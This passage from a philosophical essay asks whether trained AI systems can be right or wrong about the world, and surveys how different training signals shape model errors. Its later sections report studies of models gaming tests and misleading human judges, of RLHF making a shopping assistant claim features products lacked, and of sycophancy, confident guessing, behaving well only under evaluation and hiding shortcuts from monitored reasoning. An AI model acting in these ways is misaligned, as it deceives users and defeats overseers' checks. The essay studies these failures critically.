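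This argument is persuasive about training, but it would also exclude a small child. A two-year-old whose parents smile when she says "green" doesn't treat the smile as a reason either, and on Sellars's account she starts with mere verbal habits. Nobody thinks this prevents her from making claims when she is ten. So the question is what the trained system can do afterwards and whether anyone can hold it to what it says, not whether it understood its training.

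Floridi and colleagues have another argument, aimed at Coelho Mollo and Millière, which they set out in a formal scheme. In a situation *h* where someone has a question, let *P*human(*h*) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and *P*AI(*h*) the set that a reader draws from the model's output. The model has answered soundly if

*P*AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*human(*h*),

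that is, if everything in its answer is something the well-informed person could also have concluded. Otherwise it has hallucinated. By this standard even a true answer can be a hallucination. They count the case of a customer-service chatbot that correctly answers a programming question its designated sources don't cover.

In this scheme, a human reader always takes the last step from a string of words to a proposition. People have connected their words with the world through perception, action and shared practices, while the model has only learned patterns in those words. Floridi and colleagues conclude that any connection the model has with the world is parasitic on ours. But the scheme assumes that the reader supplies the meaning and doesn't show that the model couldn't have supplied any. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the model's connection with the world runs through people, but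 they think most human thoughts about uranium are also connected to it through other people.

Floridi and colleagues also apply their conclusion to robots, because a robot processes data from its sensors and doesn't experience the world directly. One might say the same of a brain, which processes signals from the eyes. Floridi and colleagues ultimately seem to require conscious experience. There may be good reasons to require it, but it is a different requirement from taking part in norms, and neither Brandom's argument about the parrot nor Kripke's about addition supports it.

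### Commitment, and having something at stake

A language model can connect "red" with other words, which Brandom's parrot couldn't do. If someone asks it whether a scarlet scarf is red, whether it is coloured and whether it could be green all over, it will answer much as a person would, and if challenged it will produce reasons. Its training has given it at least the outward signs of inferential skill. A follower of Brandom who wants to exclude language models therefore has to rely on the other part of his account, that a speaker undertakes commitments that others can hold her to.

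In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models fail this requirement regardless of their abilities. When a person talks to a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for the outcome, and an answer has no standing until somebody takes it up. Undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. Two people may understand a contract equally well even though only one is a party to it, and no test of their understanding will show which one. Fenoglio therefore denies that any behaviour could show that a model holds such a position, but leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system.

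If this is right, the reason a model isn't a participant has nothing to do with how well it was trained. That is more plausible as an account of who owes an apology when a chatbot gives bad advice than as an account of content. Suppose a country made some models legally liable for false statements, and its people began to challenge and fine them. It would be strange if the models' sentences then started to be about Paris when they hadn't been before. Brandom could reply that a few laws don't amount to a practice of giving and asking for reasons. But he would still have to accept that two identical networks could mean different things because people treated them differently, which is at least as odd as the case of the network with lucky weights.

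Haugeland put his objection more bluntly when he said that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, developed this objection in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for thinking committed to the world itself and not only to a representation of it. For example, a clerk might have records that list a woman as dead while she stands at his counter asking for her pension. If he has judgment, he concludes that the records are wrong, because he cares whether she is alive. A program that only compares her name with a list will reject her claim.

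Although reinforcement learning uses the word "reward", it doesn't obviously put anything at stake for a machine. A rat that gets no reward goes hungry, but a network's reward is a number used to calculate changes to its weights, and the network is no worse off when that number is low. To that extent, Haugeland and Smith are right that training by reward doesn't make a system care.

But an agent trained on checked results can behave much like the clerk. If its program passes every test instantly, it may suspect that the tests didn't run, and investigate. Haugeland would ask whether it refuses to tolerate an impossible result or is just disposed to investigate one, and Davidson's question about the "magic ingredient" applies here as it did to the chess player. A machine could also be in error even if nothing is at stake for it, just as the clerk's list is wrong about the woman although lists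 don't care about anything. Smith's requirement is more convincing as a reason not to leave certain decisions to a machine than as a condition on whether its states can be false.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Some philosophers require neither a history nor a commitment for belief. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, a woman believes that it is raining if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it were raining and her other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus held a similar view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that on such theories a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs just by responding to changes in its surroundings in ways that helped it achieve its goals.

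Suppose the designer of a simulated maze moves the exit from left to right, as the experimenter moved the rat's food, and the trained agent still turns left. Turning left would get the agent to the exit if the exit were still on the left. So if the agent wants to reach the exit, the theory implies that it believes the exit is on the left, and that belief is false. The theory therefore allows for error without mentioning norms.

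Stalnaker's account can count an agent's left turn in a maze as a mistake only by assuming what the agent wants. If the agent just wants to turn left, it has made no mistake. Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief, so many pairs of beliefs and desires will fit an agent with a single fixed response. More varied behaviour narrows them down. If the designer blocks the left passage and the agent takes a longer route to the same place, it wasn't simply trying to turn left. A maze-learner that can do this has a better claim to beliefs than one that can't, even if both were trained identically.

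Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and the ability to plan. One such agent lived in a simulated town and had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and changed its plans to suit them. It would be hard to explain those conversations without mentioning the party. This also supports attributing beliefs to the agent on the related view of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who tie having beliefs to behaving in a way that others can interpret as rational. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a machine that had all the other dispositions but no experiences would be a borderline believer.

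On these theories, how a system acquired its dispositions doesn't matter, so the network with lucky weights would believe whatever the trained model believes. They also give less support for attributing beliefs to a model that only predicts text. Such a model may continue a story about a party as well as a language agent plans a party, but it isn't clear that the model wants anything, and Stalnaker's definition applies only to systems that have desires.

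### Verdicts on four systems

RLHF makes the largest difference on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, because it adds a kind of success that depends on the facts. On most of the other accounts, a model that fails the test before RLHF also fails it afterwards. The verdicts below concern whether a system has states or outputs that are correct or incorrect about the world in their own right, or the closest thing to this that each position recognises. "Own" marks a verdict given by the position's proponents or by writers who apply their theory. "Inferred" marks one that follows from what they say about other cases.

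| Position | Maze-learning agent | Language model trained only on text | The same model after RLHF | Agent trained on checked results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: content from learning history | Yes, if reward kept states that track the maze (inferred) | Perhaps, in narrow domains such as board games (own) | Yes, where people rewarded accuracy (own) | Yes, as with robots that learn from action (inferred) |
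| Gubelmann: meaning from norms of use | No linguistic meaning, as it has no language (inferred) | It can infer what words mean; whether it understands is open (own) | The same (inferred) | The same, if it uses language (inferred) |
| Floridi and colleagues: meaning from human experience and practice | No (inferred) | No, its meaning is borrowed (own) | No (own) | No (own for language models that learn by acting, otherwise inferred) |
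| Brandom, as Fenoglio applies him: content requires commitments | No (inferred) | No commitments (own) | No commitments (own) | No commitments (inferred) |
| Haugeland and Smith: judgment requires caring about the world | No judgment (inferred) | No judgment (inferred) | No judgment (inferred) | No judgment, however carefully it checks (inferred) |
| Stalnaker and Marcus, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply them: belief as disposition | Yes, if it adapts its behaviour to reach its goals (own) | Doubtful, as it has no clear desires (inferred) | Yes, if it acts consistently towards some goal (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
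| Turner: habits work or fail | Works or fails, but isn't true or false (inferred) | The same (inferred) | The same (inferred) | The same (inferred) |

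## What the feedback in AI training holds a system to

On Turner's view, the habits of a trained system can only work or fail, and whether they work depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that the cheapest phone supports 5G. The answer works if the reward is the rating she gives at the end of the conversation, but fails if the reward depends on whether she keeps the phone.

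Engineers train AI systems on four main kinds of signal: the next word in a text, an automatic check, a person's rating, and an outcome in the physical world.

| Signal | Errors it corrects | Errors it leaves | Errors it can reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word in a text | Continuations that people rarely write | Mistakes about anything that doesn't help prediction | Falsehoods that people often write |
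| Automatic check | Answers that fail the check | Faults the check doesn't cover | Lucky guesses, and tricks that pass |
| Human rating | Mistakes the rater notices | Mistakes the rater can't see | Falsehoods the rater likes or finds convincing |
| Physical outcome | Actions that miss their target | Mistakes that make no difference to the result | Mistakes that cancel out, and whatever fools the sensor |

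### Orbits without gravity

Prediction training doesn't correct mistakes that never affect the prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such training can fail to teach. They simulated ten million solar systems in which planets orbit suns under Newton's law of gravity, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

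Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun in terms of their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation can use it to answer new questions about the same planets. So Vafa and colleagues gave the network a little extra training on forces and tested how it generalized from the examples. It predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's, and in three of them the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law.

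Researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from a list of moves. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The original training had rewarded only predictions of the next move, and the network had learned roughly as much about the board as that required.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the positions during training. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. When it received a hundred, they could read the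 dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, they could read the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well.

The network with a hundred positions described orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did before Newton explained them by forces. It predicted better than the network with two positions, which tracked forces, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So rewarding prediction did not favor tracking forces.

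On a theory like Shea's, the Keplerian network's states represent ellipses, because their match with ellipses explains its success. Since the planets did move in ellipses, we should not conclude that the network was wrong about gravity. Liu and colleagues suspect that such a network would go wrong on orbits very unlike those in its training. If so, it would resemble the pigeons that had fitted their habits to the training mammograms and failed on new ones.

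### When a guess costs nothing

Many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a person's birthday appears once in the training text, nothing else in the text will help the model work it out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that training a model to predict text can lead it to make false statements about such facts even if everything in the text is true.

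For the proof they imagine a mixed list, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half plausible falsehoods. They treat the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. A model that sorts this list badly will also produce falsehoods when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the proportion of the model's statements that are false. The proportion of the list that it sorts wrongly is err(sorting). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The last two terms are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones and because prediction training tends to keep δ low. Kalai and colleagues infer that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a text appear exactly once, a model trained on it should get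 at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach it to. But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

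If developers tune their models to do well on such tests, they will be rewarding guesses. Suppose a wrong answer cost three points instead. A model with probability *p* of being right would then gain by answering only if

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* has to be above 3/4. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing tests to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for made-up answers won't outweigh all the others. The monkeys that learned to skip hard trials avoided a penalty by doing so. Without the penalty they would have had little reason to skip, however well they could tell which trials were hard. So a system's failure to express doubt may be a fact about its scoring rule and not about what it can detect.

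### Tests and proofs

Automatic checks of computer programs have a different weakness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The model barely improved on the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, but it learned to write programs that were partly wrong and still passed the tests people thought of. Its programs also became harder to read. Student programmers who had ten minutes to judge each program approved the model's work 14.3 percentage points more often than its work before training.

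Passing a proof checker without a valid proof is much harder. Lean, a widely used checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof to prove theorems, counting each proof that Lean accepted as a success. A proof with one gap received no reward, even if a mathematician might have missed the gap. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

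The checker can't test whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and such translations can contain mistakes. Suppose someone means to ask whether all numbers of a certain kind are even, but writes a definition that no number satisfies. "All such numbers are even" is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. The system has made no mathematical mistake, but the person still doesn't have an answer to the original question.

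Penalties can also apply to the wrong part of a model's output. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but that didn't show that it took fewer.

### Convincing and correct

Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers, using a reward model trained on people's preferences. They gave 35 people three minutes per question to judge whether the model was right. After training, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They approved 46.7 per cent of its wrong answers before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards. The model had learned to support wrong answers with evidence that it picked selectively from the story or invented.

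*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind this result, which weaken it as evidence that ratings reward persuasion over truth. The network that gave the rewards never received the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded, and a correct answer would have earned the model little extra reward. The model received so little of the story that the answer was missing in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

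Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model and gave both networks the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they returned to the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole story seems to explain most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other versions, and they accept that training on people's approval can create an incentive to mislead those people.

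Together, the two experiments show that ratings can hold a model to the facts if the facts affect the ratings. In the original experiment, a true answer had no advantage over an equally plausible false one, because nothing in the story could affect the reward. Once the story could affect the reward, training for approval also made the model more accurate.

In the shopping study of Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, the facts were available to the assistant but not to the customer. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, or that it lacked it, or had no information either way. The customer could see only the price. Liang and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction:

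| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was there, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused or had only stopped reporting what it had the information to report. They asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between this probability and what the model claims. It is near 0 if the claims closely follow the measured beliefs or systematically reverse them, and near 1 if the claims are largely unrelated to them. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit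 as speech that is indifferent to truth. They concluded that RLHF had changed the model's claims much more than its beliefs.

This is good evidence that approval can reward a falsehood even when the model has the correct information. It is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because training might also have shaped its answers to multiple-choice questions. One could say that the model believed the phone lacked 5G, or that it was disposed to answer one way in quizzes and another way with customers.

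Other work finds that models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, although it gave them no new information. The paper suggests RLHF is the cause, since people may be more likely to ask for reconsideration when an answer is bad, but infers this from behaviour alone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias towards agreement in people's preferences can carry over into rewards and then into behaviour. In an extreme case in April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it so agreeable that, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it encouraged a user who claimed to be God.

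### Waiting to see what happens

A customer who rates the shopping assistant a month later will know whether her phone supports 5G. Companies can't easily wait that long for every rating, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes that the people or models giving the ratings first see a simulation of what would happen next. In three kinds of advice-giving task, models trained this way were more useful to people than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied. The improvement depends on the simulation being right. If it wrongly showed the phone connecting to a 5G network, a false recommendation would still earn a good rating.

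A physical outcome, such as a dropped cup breaking, doesn't depend on what the engineers expected. But training needs a sensor to register the outcome, and a system can sometimes trigger the sensor without achieving the outcome. If a robot is rewarded whenever a scale under a recycling bin registers extra weight, it may learn to put bottles in the bin or to lean on the bin. Training on outcomes can also reward two mistakes that cancel out, as when a robot grasps a cup despite misjudging both the distance to it and the length of its own arm.

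A fielder would have trouble getting away with a trick like leaning on the bin. He sees where the ball goes, the first baseman catches it or doesn't, the umpire makes a call, and the other team may score. To fake success on all these checks at once, he would more or less have to make the throw. The combination of checks is a better reason to trust his habit than the mere fact that results have corrected it.

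### Habituation and reinforcement

Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things until they have a stable disposition to respond well to danger. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that this kind of habituation differs from reinforcement learning in what the learning signal tracks and in how the resulting dispositions carry over to new situations. On Zare's account, reinforcement learning, like habituation, changes more than outward behaviour, because RLHF alters a model's weights and internal states a great deal. Training for an evaluator's approval can create good habits, but it can also create a habit of flattery, or of behaving well only during tests.

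Zare proposes a way to tell these apart. Researchers would disturb a model's internal state for a while, then stop and see whether it returns to behaving well without the original prompt or reward cue. They would compare it with a second model that did equally well in ordinary tests but had learned from the cues that mark a test rather than from the reasons for behaving well. If both models recovered in the same way, the experiment would not distinguish them. If only one recovered, researchers would still have to judge whether the behaviour it returned to was good, since bad dispositions can be stable too.

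Zare is right that the signal matters, but differences in the signal don't separate habituation from reinforcement learning. A boy whose father praises him for looking brave may learn to look brave in front of him but run away when his father isn't there. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement, but Lean checked its proofs, and the result didn't depend on whether anybody liked them. The useful distinction is between signals that depend on what matters and signals that depend on its appearance, and people and machines can learn from either.

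### Changing a state to see whether it was false

The question about the shopping assistant's beliefs was whether something inside it represented the phone correctly while it told the customer something else. Researchers often start on such questions by training a probe, a simple program that reads some fact from a network's internal activity. Liu and colleagues used probes to find the forces and ellipses. But a network can carry information that it never uses, as a fielder's bruise carries information about the ball. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how philosophers raised this point with researchers who claimed to have found beliefs in language models. To show that an internal state affects what a network does, researchers have to change that state and see how the network responds.

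*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. A researcher suspects that the network checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. She thinks she has found the part of the network that represents whether the first two match.

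1. She runs the network on 0, 0, 1, 1. Both pairs match, so the output is 1.
2. She runs it on 0, 1, 1, 1, where the first pair doesn't match, and records the activity of the part she is interested in.
3. She runs it on 0, 0, 1, 1 again, but replaces that part's activity with what she recorded.

If she is right, the output should now be 0. The part represents the first pair as different when it is the same, and the output is wrong in just the way this falsehood predicts. Geiger and colleagues express the general requirement as an equation:

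τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the procedure the researcher thinks it carries out, and i is a change to the network. The function ω gives the matching change to the procedure, and τ translates the network's states into the procedure's terms. The two sides have to agree for every change in the chosen set.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied the same idea to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "The coach that the players like ___ late", the right verb is "is", because "the players" belongs to the relative clause. Changing the state that marks this clause should make the model more inclined to choose "are". All of BERT's layers carried information about where relative clauses begin and end, but changing it affected the verb as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers. A probe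 alone would therefore have been misleading about the other layers.

To test for a naturally occurring misrepresentation, researchers take a case where the model gives a wrong answer and the probe reads a false value, then change the state towards the true one. If the answer improves, the error probably came from the state. If it doesn't, the state may have been irrelevant, or the network may have mishandled it. In the urn game, an act could fail because the signal was false or because the receiver mishandled a true one, and this test is a way to tell such cases apart. Jacqueline Harding set out three conditions for representation in 2023: the state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) takes an improvement of this kind as evidence that the third condition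 is met. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats that condition as unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation, but the test is still useful for finding out why a particular answer was wrong.

These tests can't establish content by themselves. The researcher has to propose what a state represents before she can say which value is true, and two proposals may predict the same changes. In Othello, a state that represents the board and one that represents only the legal moves would often have the same effects. The tests also cover only what a state does now, so an untrained network that had the right weights by chance would pass them too. Someone who thinks content depends on history has to look at the training signal to find out how the state came to have its effects.

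### What this does to Turner's claim

Turner said that feedback makes habits accountable to the world. The experiments support a narrower claim, that feedback makes a habit accountable to whatever the feedback depends on. Turner can accept this, since what a reward depends on is a matter of fact, which Chandna and colleagues discovered by reading code and changing the inputs. But it makes the fielder a less typical example than he seemed, because where a ball lands doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas people learn manners, rituals and much of their language from other people's reactions. Those habits may be accountable mainly to what other people will accept, as a model's are after RLHF.

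The shopping study is harder for Turner, because he wants pragmatic correctness to be enough. The assistant's ratings had improved, and Liang and colleagues could describe what had gone wrong only by comparing its claims with the facts about the products. Turner could answer that the habit fails in the end, because the customer will be disappointed when the phone arrives. That is a good answer for phones, but if a chatbot gives someone the wrong birthday for a dead relative, the date is wrong even if the person never finds out and nothing ever goes badly because of it.

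Normativists can accept all these findings without giving up their main claim. Lean checks what follows from what, so it holds a system to the relations Brandom cares about most. A mathematician can also use the resulting proof as a reason to believe the theorem. Brandom would still say that Lean rejects a bad step much as iron rusts in wet air, without understanding why the step is bad. On his view, the system that wrote the proof hasn't committed itself to defending it, even if it can produce further proofs when someone objects.

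Naturalists and normativists will still disagree about the shopping assistant. It told the customer that the phone had 5G, but in the multiple-choice question it might have given a high probability to the phone not having 5G. If a salesman did this, the customer could ask him which answer he stood by and hold him to it. Engineers can train the assistant until its two answers agree. A naturalist will think that this removes the fault, while a normativist will say that the engineers have corrected the assistant without anyone holding it to what it said.
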